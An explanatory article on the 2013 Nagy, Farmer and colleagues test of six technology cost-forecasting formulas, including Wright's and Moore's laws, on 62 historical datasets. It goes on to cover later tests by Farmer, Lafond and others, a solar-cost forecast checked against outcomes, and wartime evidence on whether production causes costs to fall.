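# The 2013 test of technology forecasting laws by Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik

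## Formulas for falling technology costs, 1936 to 2012

Many products get cheaper over the decades, and engineers and economists have proposed several formulas for how fast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six of these formulas on historical records of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory. They fitted each formula only to the years before some past date, then compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law, under which cost falls as cumulative production grows, forecast best. Moore's law, under which cost falls as time passes, came close behind.

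### Cost and production

The paper's only measure of progress is unit cost (y), the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit of a technology, such as a watt of solar panel or a megabit of memory. The other two quantities are annual production (q), the number of units made in one year, and cumulative production (x), the number made in all years up to and including that one. If an industry makes 10 units in its first year, 20 in its second and 40 in its third, annual production in the third year is 40 and cumulative production is 70.

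Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that unit cost is a crude measure. Computers also vary in speed, storage capacity and size, and a transistor on a modern chip differs from the separate component of the 1950s. Makers sometimes spend their savings on quality. Builders of gas-fired power plants often accepted a more expensive plant in return for better efficiency, so construction costs alone would miss much of the improvement.

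Another difficulty is that researchers usually have to use prices, because companies seldom publish their costs, and prices can diverge from costs for years. In the 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, described a typical pattern in which the maker of a new product keeps its price up while its costs fall, until competition forces the price down suddenly.

### The six formulas

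Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the oldest of the formulas in 1936, in an article on the cost of airplanes. In its modern form it is

y = B x^(-w)

where B is the cost of the first unit and w, the Wright exponent, sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies unit cost by the same factor, 2^(-w). On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes the relationship is a straight line.

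If w = 0.32, every doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by about 20%, because 2^(-0.32) is about 0.80. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. Halving the cost takes 1/w doublings, here about 3.1, so cumulative production must grow nearly ninefold. The 20% reduction is the classic figure for aircraft. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, described an eighth plane that took 80% of the labour of the fourth, and a hundredth that took 80% of the labour of the fiftieth. Each successive doubling requires more production for the same percentage reduction. The first takes one extra airplane, and a later one may take thousands.

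*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967) restates Wright's own claim as one about labour cost averaged over all the planes built so far, whereas the modern formula concerns the cost of the latest unit. If the running average follows a power law with exponent w, then after the first few units the cost of the latest unit follows one with the same exponent, at about 1 - w times the level. The exponent sets the slope that a forecaster extrapolates, so the difference matters little for forecasting.

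The usual explanation for Wright's law is learning by doing. Workers and managers find better methods as they make a product, and cumulative production is a proxy for their effort. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) reports that Wright himself avoided calling his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it, only one of which is unambiguously about learning. The other two fit ordinary economies of scale just as well.

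Later users dropped the caution. The Boston Consulting Group renamed the relationship the "experience curve" and claimed in 1968 that all costs fall without limit, by 20 to 30% with each doubling (a w between 0.32 and 0.51). Thompson accepts the pattern as one of the best documented in economics, but thinks there is too little direct evidence that organisational learning causes it.

Gordon Moore's contribution began as a forecast about one industry, in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), which he wrote for the trade magazine *Electronics* while research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He observed that, at any given time, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. Below that number, too few components share the packaging cost, and above it, too many chips come out faulty. The number was about 50 in 1965 and had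 been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this forecast, having drawn a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page about the law.

Moore's law in the popular sense is about the number of transistors on a chip. The version in the 2013 test is about cost, and applies to any technology:

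y = B exp(-m t)

Here t is time in years and m is the rate of decline, so that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Moore made a forecast of this kind in the 1965 article as well, expecting the cost of a component to fall to a tenth within five years, which gives m = 0.46, or a decline of about 37% a year. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, pointed out that restating the law in terms of cost allows it to be applied to power stations, which have no equivalent of a transistor count. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe costs that tend to fall exponentially at a different rate for each technology, and on this reading computing is unusual only in how fast its costs fall.

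The generalised law offers no causal explanation for falling costs, or at least none that anyone can act on. Its only input is time, so its cost forecast for 2030 is the same regardless of research budgets, sales or anything else that happens before then.

C. Goddard attacked the learning interpretation directly in a 1982 article titled "Debunking the learning curve". On Goddard's account cost falls because of economies of scale. A bigger factory makes each unit more cheaply, and past production has nothing to do with it:

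y = B q^(-s)

The constant s corresponds to w in Wright's law, but Goddard's formula uses annual production instead of cumulative production. The two formulas can give similar results while an industry grows, but they differ once growth stops. If output levels off, cumulative production keeps rising, so cost continues to fall under Wright's law but stays constant under Goddard's formula. If output shrinks, cost rises under Goddard's formula, which cannot happen under Wright's law because cumulative production never falls.

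The economists Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen combined the two ideas in 2000, in a study of a large specialty chemical producer. Their formula has one term for this year's production and another for everything made before this year:

y = B q^(-s) (x - q)^(-w)

Their explanation is less familiar than learning by doing. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) summarise it in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* A company that has produced a lot expects to produce a lot more, so it has more reason to pay for research that will make each unit cheaper. In this account, costs fall as experience grows because of the research.

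William Nordhaus, an economist known for his work on climate change, wrote down a formula in 2009 with both time and cumulative production in it:

y = B exp(-m t) x^(-w)

Nordhaus's formula allows part of the decline in cost to come from production and part to occur regardless of how much is produced. In a paper whose title begins "The perils of the learning model", Nordhaus warned that past data may not reveal the size of each part, especially since cheaper goods also sell more.

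For completeness, Nagy and colleagues added a sixth formula, a variant of Wright's law with a one-year lag, in which cost depends on total production up to the end of the previous year.

| Formula | Unit cost | What a forecaster must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wright (1936) | y = B x^(-w) | Future cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged one year | y = B (x - q)^(-w) | Cumulative production up to the year before |
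| Moore (1965), generalised | y = B exp(-m t) | A date |
| Goddard (1982) | y = B q^(-s) | Future annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) | y = B q^(-s) (x - q)^(-w) | Annual production and prior cumulative production |
| Nordhaus (2009) | y = B exp(-m t) x^(-w) | A date and future cumulative production |

The last column matters in practice because only Moore's law gives a cost for 2030 directly. Wright's law gives the cost at, say, the millionth unit, so a forecaster must also forecast production to estimate when that unit will be made.

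### What hung on the choice

If a technology has w = 0.32 and its cumulative production has been doubling every three years, its cost has been halving about every 9.4 years, and Moore's law would fit the dates and costs equally well. If a government then buys enough to make cumulative production double every 18 months, the cost will halve about every 4.7 years under Wright's law. Under Moore's law it will still take 9.4 years, so the government will have bought many units while they were expensive without making the technology cheaper any sooner.

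A lot of climate policy depends on how technology costs fall. Solar panels and wind turbines were at first more expensive than fossil fuels, and part of the economic case for subsidising them early is that the subsidies bring the cost down. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) cites a 1998 survey of energy and climate models in which including learning roughly halved the estimated cost of reducing emissions.

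Alberth was also interested in the "learning investment" in a new technology, which is the total that buyers pay above the price of the established alternative until the new one breaks even. This total is very sensitive to the slope of the curve. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, cumulative production has to grow about 74-fold for cost to fall to a quarter of its present level. The figure is 48-fold at 22% per doubling and 127-fold at 18%. An error of two percentage points is small for a slope fitted to a dozen noisy data points.

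Under Goddard's formula, a buyer's burst of purchases would lower cost only while the higher volume lasted. If Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen were right about the cause, subsidies should work mainly by persuading companies that a large market is coming. So a formula can forecast well and still be a poor guide to policy. Lafond and colleagues wrote that Wright's law can be used for policy forecasts provided that experience actually causes the lower cost.

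### Forecast tests before 2013

Most of the support for these formulas came from their fit to past data, but even an excellent fit is weak evidence that a formula can forecast. An analyst would plot old costs against cumulative production, draw the best line, and report how close the points lay to it. Asher (1956) had already questioned, in the RAND Corporation report *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, whether airframe costs really followed a straight line on logarithmic scales.

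The formulas fit past costs well partly because the analyst picks the constants after seeing the data, so that the line will pass near the points. An extra constant can never make the fit worse, so a formula with three constants, like that of Nordhaus, will always match the past at least as well as the simpler formulas it contains, even when the third constant is only tracking noise. A cost that has fallen steadily will also correlate strongly with almost anything that has risen steadily over the same years, whether or not the two are connected. Formulas that give similar results for the past can therefore give very different forecasts, as in the example of the government buying in bulk.

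The remedy is hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data available at some past date, forecasting the later years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. The economist Armen Alchian published an early test of this general kind, on airframes, in 1963, but such tests remained rare.

Alberth tested experience-curve forecasts on 12 technologies, including solar panels, memory chips, the Ford Model T, Brazilian ethanol and several bulk chemicals. Alberth fitted a curve to the first two data points of each record, forecast the cost after one to six further doublings of cumulative production, and noted the errors, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This gave up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead. A doubling typically took two to six years.

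The forecasts were nearly unbiased when Alberth measured errors as ratios, with actual costs above the curve by about as much as below it. At six doublings the average error was still only about 5%, though just four technologies had records long enough to include. Measured in dollars, the forecasts were too low on average, because a cost at twice the forecast is 100% too high, while a cost at half the forecast is only 50% too low.

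Individual forecasts can also be far off even when the average error is near zero. For electricity from combined-cycle gas turbines, forecasts two doublings ahead ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it, while the total cost decline over 16 years was about 22%. Estimates of the learning investment were much less accurate. With Brazilian ethanol, buyers had already spent about 70% of the eventual total before the curve could estimate that total to within a factor of ten. More data did not reliably improve the forecasts either, since later ones were less biased but their spread was about 50% larger. For solar panels, the curve had flattened towards the end of the record, and Alberth could not tell from the data whether this was a lasting change or a pause.

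None of this shows whether cumulative production predicts costs better than time does. Alberth addressed that question in the journal version of the work, published in 2008. Lafond and colleagues report that the experience curve proved "vastly superior" to a time trend there. On its face, this strongly supported Wright's law over Moore's and the case for early subsidies.

Two limitations weaken Alberth's result somewhat. Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and warned that all of them had had at least some success, so the sample provided no evidence about technologies that stalled or failed. The test also gave the experience curve an advantage by supplying actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Someone using Wright's law in 1985 to predict a cost in 1995 would first have had to guess ten years of production.

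## The 2013 test of six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues wanted a much larger sample than the 12 technologies Alberth had tested. They searched research articles, government reports and market research for technologies with annual figures for both unit cost and production. They used every record they found that covered at least ten years without a gap and whose unit kept the same function throughout.

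Sixty-two records met these conditions. Each covers 10 to 39 years, and Nagy and colleagues sorted them into four groups: chemical, hardware, energy and other. According to MIT News, the technologies range from aluminium, manganese and beer to computers, solar cells, aircraft and cars. Trancik told MIT News that many formulas had been proposed but data for testing them was hard to find.

The records went into the Performance Curve Database, a public website of the Santa Fe Institute, the research centre in New Mexico where Nagy worked. The database had much looser rules than the 2013 test. Anyone could upload data, anonymously if they wished, and records could have missing years or use measures other than cost.

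Most of the technologies in the sample are probably chemicals. Farmer and Lafond later used a very similar set of 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and classed 43 of them as chemicals (including metals such as aluminium and magnesium) and only four as hardware. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) has a chart of all 66. Many of the chemical records stop around 1970 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The company had been promoting the experience curve for years, so its choice of industries may not have been neutral.

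### How the hindcasts worked

Suppose a record covers 1960 to 1979. Nagy and colleagues would fit a formula to the years before 1970 and use it to forecast the later years up to 1979. Then they would move the dividing date to 1971, refit the formula, and forecast again. They repeated this for every feasible pair of years, for every technology and formula.

They fitted each formula by ordinary least squares, which finds the constants that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the logarithms of the actual and fitted costs. If i is the year of the forecast and j the year it is for, the logarithmic error is

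e = log(actual cost in year j) - log(forecast cost for year j)

An error of zero means a perfect forecast, and a positive error means that the technology turned out more expensive than the formula predicted.

Like Alberth, Nagy and colleagues used actual production in year j for the formulas that depend on it. This gave those formulas an advantage over Moore's law, because a real forecaster would have to predict production too. A formula such as Wright's law that was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law in this test could easily be less accurate in practice.

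The forecasts also started from the fitted line, not from the latest known cost. If a technology's cost was 20% above its trend in 1970, the forecast for 1971 assumed it would return to the trend almost immediately. Nagy and colleagues considered starting from the latest cost, as Farmer and Lafond later did, but kept the line because earlier authors had presented the formulas that way and it gave more stable errors.

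Long records counted for much more than short ones because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length. A 39-year record can supply more than 15 times as many forecasts as a 10-year record. The forecasts with the longest horizons all came from a few technologies. The longest records were for primary aluminium, primary magnesium, transistors and DRAM (a type of computer memory). In Farmer and Lafond's similar dataset, only 12 of the 66 records cover 25 years or more.

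### The error model

Simply averaging the errors would have been misleading, because errors grow with the horizon and some technologies are much harder to forecast than others. Nagy and colleagues instead built a statistical model of the errors themselves. They worked with the root error, r, which is the square root of the absolute logarithmic error. They had tried a range of power transformations, and the square root came closest to growing along a straight line as the horizon lengthened. The model is

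r = (a_f + a_d) + (b_f + b_d)(j - i) + noise

Here f stands for the formula and d for the technology's dataset. The intercept a_f is the formula's root error at a horizon of zero, and the slope b_f is how much the root error grows with each additional year of the horizon. The terms a_d and b_d adjust the intercept and slope for each technology. Beer, for example, has negative values for both, because its costs were easier to forecast than average.

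Estimating a_d and b_d separately for 62 technologies would have taken 124 parameters. Nagy and colleagues instead treated them as random effects, assuming that each technology's pair of adjustments came from the same two-dimensional normal distribution centred on zero, which takes only three parameters to describe. Under this assumption, the adjustments for a technology outside the sample should come from that distribution too, so a forecaster can estimate its likely errors without a long history of forecasts for it.

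The model has 16 parameters. Ten are the intercepts and slopes of five formulas (Nordhaus's formula was no longer included), three describe the spread among technologies, and three describe the noise. Fitting a separate line to every combination of technology and formula would have required 620 parameters.

The model also has to account for similar forecasts having similar errors. A forecast for 1978 made in 1970 uses almost the same data as one made in 1971, so both will usually be wrong in the same direction. In the model, the correlation between two errors is weaker when their starting years and target years are further apart. Nagy and colleagues had 37,745 errors to analyse, or 7,549 per formula, and if they had treated all of these as independent evidence, even a trivial difference between two formulas could have looked statistically significant.

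As a simplification, the model uses the same adjustments a_d and b_d for all formulas, which may affect the ranking. It treats a technology that is hard to forecast with Wright's law as equally hard to forecast with Moore's. If a formula suits some technologies better than others, the model counts that effect as noise.

### What "2.5% per year" means

All five formulas had similar errors, with intercepts between 0.16 and 0.19 and slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. In the abstract, Nagy and colleagues summarise the slope as a typical rate of 2.5% per year.

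The 2.5% means that the root error rises by 0.025 a year, not that a forecast becomes 2.5% less accurate each year and is off by about 25% after ten. Squaring the root error and then undoing the logarithm gives the error in cost. With an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025, the root error at ten years is 0.17 + 0.25 = 0.42. Its square is about 0.176, and 10^0.176 is 1.5, so the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

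| Years ahead | Root error | Logarithmic error | Typical ratio between actual and forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.038 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.087 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.420 | 0.176 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.670 | 0.449 | 2.81 |

These ratios assume base-10 logarithms. The paper's equations do not specify a base, but the caption to a chart of Wright's law errors equates an error of 10^0.5 with a forecast three times the actual cost, which only makes sense in base 10. With natural logarithms, the typical ratios would be about 1.2 at ten years and 1.6 at twenty. The ratios are also slightly too low as averages, because squaring the average square root of the errors gives a smaller number than averaging the errors themselves.

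An error of a factor of 2.8 matters less for technologies whose costs fall quickly. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond, and at that rate it drops to about an eighth in 20 years. A forecast that is off by a factor of 2.8 would still give the right direction and rough scale of the change. If costs fall by 2% a year, they drop by only a third in 20 years, and an error of that size would be larger than the change itself.

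### The ranking

Nordhaus's formula did worst. It fitted the past well but gave large and erratic errors when forecasting, so Nagy and colleagues removed it before they compared the others. They saw this as a sign of overfitting, with the extra constant tracking noise. The result also supports Nordhaus's warning about separating the effects of production and time.

Among the remaining five, Goddard's formula had a significantly higher intercept than any of the others at the 5% level, so it was the worst for short-term forecasts. Nagy and colleagues concluded that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks, which suggests some learning in addition to economies of scale. Since Goddard's formula was only slightly worse, they thought economies of scale were important too. However, this was a weak test of Goddard's formula, because it differs most from Wright's when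 output shrinks, and annual production rarely fell much in these records.

The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen performed worse at long horizons. Its slope was significantly steeper than those of Wright's law, lagged Wright and Goddard. Nagy and colleagues again suspected overfitting, because the formula has one more constant than those three.

Moore's law also did slightly worse than Wright's law at long horizons, but the difference in slope was only borderline significant. The evidence that Wright's law beat Moore's is therefore thin, and it comes from a test that gave Wright's law an advantage, because its forecasts used actual future production.

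The gaps were also small in practical terms. With an intercept of 0.17, forecasts ten years ahead are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 at the flattest slope in the reported range and 1.6 at the steepest. At 20 years, the factors are 2.6 and 3.4. Trancik told MIT News that some of the proposals did "markedly better than others", which is true if you include Nordhaus's formula. In the paper, she and her colleagues described the differences among the other five as "not dramatic".

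The choice of technology mattered far more than the choice of formula. The adjustments for technology ranged from about -0.10 to 0.17 for the intercept and from -0.018 to 0.015 for the slope, roughly ten times the differences between formulas. With an intercept of 0.17 and an average slope of 0.025, the typical ten-year error is a factor of 1.14 at the lowest slope adjustment and 2.1 at the highest.

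Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium, whose costs change slowly, were among the easiest technologies to forecast. Farmer and Lafond later found that the faster a technology's cost falls, the more it tends to fluctuate from year to year, though they knew of no prior reason to expect this. As a result, the technologies with the fastest-falling costs also tend to have the largest forecast errors.

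### The solar forecast

Nagy and colleagues illustrated their method by forecasting the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They fitted Moore's law to costs from 1977 to 2009 and projected it forward. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. At the time, electricity from coal cost about 5 cents at the power plant. The solar figures exclude storage.

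The ranges show the expected error, not confidence limits, so an outcome somewhat outside them would be unsurprising. They also support reading the errors as base-10 logarithms. In base 10, they imply an intercept of about 0.22 and a slope of about 0.03 for solar, which makes solar somewhat harder to forecast than the average technology. In natural logarithms, the slope would have to be about 0.046, steeper than for any technology in the sample.

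The forecast for 2020 turned out to be too low by a factor of about two. In 2010 the US government set a target of 10 cents for unsubsidised home solar by 2020. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* reported that home systems were 93% of the way to that target in early 2020. The starting level was 52 cents, according to the Department of Energy's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade*. If the 93% measures progress from 52 cents to 10, the cost in 2020 was about 13 cents, just above the top of the forecast range. Adjusting for inflation since 2009 would bring the cost within that range.

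Solar electricity from large power plants reached 6 cents by 2017, as the Department of Energy announced in *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017), but electricity from home systems still cost 16 cents that year. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two-thirds that of home systems, so the equivalent forecast for large plants in 2020 would have been about 4 cents.

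More recent official figures have to be converted to a cost per kilowatt-hour. The Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* puts a home system without storage at $2.95 per watt in early 2025, plus $34 a year per kilowatt for upkeep, in 2024 dollars and before subsidies to the owner. An average US home system produces 15.7% of what it would if it ran at full power all the time, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Residential PV*. Over 30 years, this works out to roughly 16 cents per kilowatt-hour at an interest rate of 5% above inflation, about 13 cents at 3% and about 20 cents at 7%. The financial firm Lazard gives a range of 12 to 28 cents, according to PV Tech's *LCOE ranges tighten in Lazard’s latest financial report*.

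US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2009 and 2024, so 16 cents is about 11 cents in 2009 money. The forecast line passes through about 3.5 cents in 2025. The actual cost is about three times the forecast, which is close to the typical error the model implies for solar 16 years ahead. The comparison is rough, because the cost per kilowatt-hour depends heavily on sunshine and interest rates, and the assumptions behind the 2013 figures may have been different.

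The forecast of 2 cents in 2030 now looks out of reach for American homes. Upkeep alone costs about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 cents in 2009 money. Panels, once the main expense, make up only about an eighth of the cost of a home system at the 2024 US price of $0.39 per watt. Most of the rest goes on other equipment, labour, paperwork and the installer's overheads. Farmer and Lafond had already noted that these other costs were falling more slowly than the price of panels.

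### Technologies that never entered the data

Five days after the paper appeared, Nordhaus raised an objection in a news story from the journal *Nature*, which Scientific American reprinted as *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. "History is written only about the victors," he said. Technologies that fail in the market leave no long record of costs and production, so they never enter the dataset. Nordhaus concluded that the formulas cannot predict the path of very young technologies, and thought this was one reason it is so hard to tell which new energy technologies will survive.

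Nagy and colleagues used all the available data that met their rules, so they could not have picked technologies to suit a favoured formula. But this does not answer Nordhaus, because the availability of data depends on a technology's success. A product that companies abandon after six years cannot have ten years of production data. Nagy and colleagues also argued that a large number of independent records would make the biases in the data random. That works for separate measurement errors, but every technology in the sample had to last long enough to supply the required data, and adding more such records would not remove the resulting bias.

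The sample also included technologies that did not become much cheaper, however. In Farmer and Lafond's similar dataset, 13 of the 66 technologies showed no statistically significant fall in cost. One was refined cane sugar, which was also in the 2013 test. Another was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. So the data include products that people kept buying even though they did not get cheaper. The data do lack products that people stopped buying early on.

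The typical errors in the 2013 test therefore apply to established technologies, and errors for a new one could be much larger. It is harder to judge how leaving out failed technologies affected the ranking. They are among the cases that would have been best for distinguishing between Wright's law and Moore's law, because production stalls when a technology fails. Under Wright's law its cost should then stop falling, while under Moore's law it should keep falling at the same rate.

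## Why Wright and Moore tied, and what later tests changed

Production grew fairly steadily in almost every record that Nagy and colleagues had. When growth is steady, Wright's law and Moore's law give nearly the same forecasts, for reasons Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979. Technologies with stalled production would have been useful to tell the laws apart.

### Sahal's identity

Suppose that unit cost falls exponentially, so y = B exp(-m t), while cumulative production grows exponentially, so x = A exp(g t). The production equation can be rearranged as t = (1/g) log(x/A). Putting this in place of t in the cost equation gives

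y = B (x/A)^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g and a different constant in front. If a technology has m = 0.10 and g = 0.30, then w = 0.33, and we cannot tell from its record whether time or production brought the cost down.

Nagy and colleagues estimated m, g and w separately for each of 62 technologies and plotted w against m/g. The points fell close to the line where the two are equal, which they took as confirmation of Sahal's conjecture. But if the logarithm of cumulative production rises in a perfectly straight line, least squares will give w = m/g however the cost changes, even if it jumps around or rises. The match therefore shows that production grew steadily, but is very little evidence about which law is right.

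Lafond and colleagues later repeated the check on 51 technologies with a different method of estimation. These are five of their results:

| Technology | m | g | m/g | Measured w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.031 | 0.158 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Danish wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

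The match is poor for magnesium and wind turbines because their production grew erratically. For wind turbines, the standard deviation of the yearly growth in cumulative production was almost as large as the average growth.

### When the two laws diverge

The technology in the earlier example had m = 0.10 and g = 0.30. If its cumulative production starts growing at 0.60 a year, its cost will fall at 0.33 × 0.60 = 0.20 a year under Wright's law and keep falling at 0.10 under Moore's. After ten years, the cost will be 14% of its starting level under Wright's law and 37% under Moore's. If growth instead slows to 0.05 a year, the cost after ten years will be 85% under Wright's law and still 37% under Moore's.

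A boom has to last for years to have this effect, because the growth rate of cumulative production changes slowly. If the growth rate of annual production jumps from 0.30 to 0.60 a year, cumulative production will be growing at only about 0.51 three years later.

Nagy and colleagues gave a similar example with solar panels, and acknowledged that their database had too few cases of non-exponential production to tell the two laws apart. They still expected Moore's law to do significantly worse over longer periods, partly because of their earlier work on computing.

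*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information. Five of the series went back to the nineteenth century, and the technologies ranged from punch cards and mechanical calculators to optical disks and supercomputers. In all six, the doubling time had shrunk, and statistical tests rejected a constant exponential rate. The data were not sufficient to determine whether progress had sped up continuously or had switched once from a slower rate to a faster one.

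A forecaster in 1900 who assumed a constant rate of progress, as Moore's law does, would have greatly underestimated later progress. The 2011 analysis did not include production, so it does not directly support Wright's law.

### Shocks that accumulate

Farmer co-wrote the 2013 paper, but he and Lafond later objected that its statistical model was trend-stationary. In such a model, costs scatter around a fixed line and a shock in one year has no effect on the next. If you knew the line exactly, you could forecast 20 years ahead as accurately as one year ahead. In practice errors grow with the horizon, and Farmer and Lafond thought the 2013 paper had needed ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different horizons.

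Their alternative was a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) - m + shock

In this model, if a materials shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected, the price then falls at the usual rate from the higher level and stays 20% above its old path unless other shocks cancel the increase. Farmer and Lafond found that the model forecast better on average, especially at short horizons.

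It also gives a simple formula for the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost:

K² (τ + τ²/n)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the horizon in years, and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate m. Each future year adds an independent shock with variance K², so the shocks contribute K²τ after τ years. The estimate of m is an average of n changes, so its variance is K²/n. An error in m recurs every year, so it contributes K²τ²/n after τ years.

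For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15 (in natural logarithms) from 33 yearly changes. The formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 1.7 for a ten-year forecast. With only five past changes, the factor would be about 2.3.

Before testing the model, Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly, such as nuclear power and crude oil, leaving 53. They chose which to drop using the complete records, but an analyst in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that did get cheaper, and may be too small for one whose costs might not fall.

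Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One explanation is that shocks come in runs, so an unusually bad year for costs tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. However, the average value estimated directly from the individual records was only 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something else the model lacks, such as changes in the underlying rate of progress.

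There was also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few records were long enough to test this. But forecasts improved when they used more past data, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond tried in their main comparison. Old data would have helped less if rates of progress had changed often.

The full model's median forecast for the price of solar panels in 2030 is about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, down from $0.82 in 2013. The model gives roughly a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42, and a 5% chance of a price above the 2013 level.

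### Wright against Moore again

Farmer and Lafond considered only Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues then rewrote Wright's law in the same way, so that the change in cost each year depends on that year's growth in cumulative production and a random shock. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, dropping DNA sequencing because it had no production data and electric cookers because their production had not grown. As in the earlier tests, they assumed the forecaster knew future production.

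Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly ahead, and mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. When one law's forecast was much too low, the other's usually was too. So the near-tie of 2013 did not depend on the trend-stationary model.

Lafond and colleagues also derived the expected squared error for Wright's law, leaving aside runs of shocks:

σ² (τ + (τ²/n) × G²/(v + g²))

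σ corresponds to K, g is the average past growth of cumulative production, v is the variance of that growth, and G is its average future growth. If production has always grown at the same rate and continues to, then v = 0 and G = g, and the formula becomes that of Moore's law. Erratic past growth makes Wright's law more accurate because it gives the forecaster more evidence of how cost responds to production.

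If growth has been steady and a government then doubles it, G²/g² is 4, so the part of the squared error that comes from misjudging w quadruples. Wright's law is therefore less reliable when a policy raises growth, which is when it would be most useful to know whether the law holds.

Cumulative production rarely grows erratically because it is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.26 for annual production but only 0.04 for cumulative production. Some of the smoothness may come from how Lafond and colleagues estimated what each industry had made before its record began. They assumed that production had previously grown at the average rate seen in the record.

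They concluded that if business continues as usual, Moore's law is just as good as Wright's law for forecasting the cost at a given date, and it is more convenient.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

Cheaper goods sell more, so falling costs could be causing the growth in production. Nordhaus built a small model of this problem, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out in full. In the model, cost would fall at a rate a even without any production. It also falls with cumulative production, with a true exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons other than price, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by ε%. If production grows exponentially, someone who fits Wright's law will measure

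w = (a + b d)/(d + a ε)

Suppose that producing more has no effect on cost, so b = 0, and that a = 0.05, d = 0.10 and ε = 1. Production then grows at 0.15 a year, and the measured w is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. This corresponds to the classic 20% cost reduction per doubling, even though production did not cause the reduction. A government that bought in bulk because of this figure would not lower the cost by doing so.

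If lower prices were the only reason for rising sales (d = 0), the measured w would be 1/ε, which depends only on how customers respond to prices and not on manufacturing. But if cost falls only through production (a = 0), the experience curve is real, and the measured w equals b however strongly customers respond to price.

Some technologies have improved significantly with very little accumulated production experience, according to a 2015 study by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee that Lafond and colleagues cite in their paper on experience curves. Much of this progress came before commercial production, while the technologies were still in the laboratory. In 2016, Magee and other colleagues found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience had not grown exponentially.

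These findings show that technologies can improve without production, which would not happen if Wright's law were the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence about industries that already produce on a large scale, where improvement may have different sources. The 2016 study also measured experience by the number of patents each year, which is a poor substitute for the number of units made.

### Evidence from the Second World War

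To measure how production itself affects cost, researchers need a case where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues found one in American military production during the Second World War. The government ordered weapons according to battlefield needs, and orders rose steeply before levelling off and falling. Cumulative production was therefore less closely correlated with time than usual.

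Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car went down more or less continuously, even while production was falling. This is hard to explain with Goddard's formula, under which lower annual production should have raised the cost.

The researchers assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the decline in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with time. Their basic equation was Nordhaus's 2009 formula, which includes both variables.

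| Wartime data | Number of series | Reduction per doubling of cumulative production | Share of decline attributed to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

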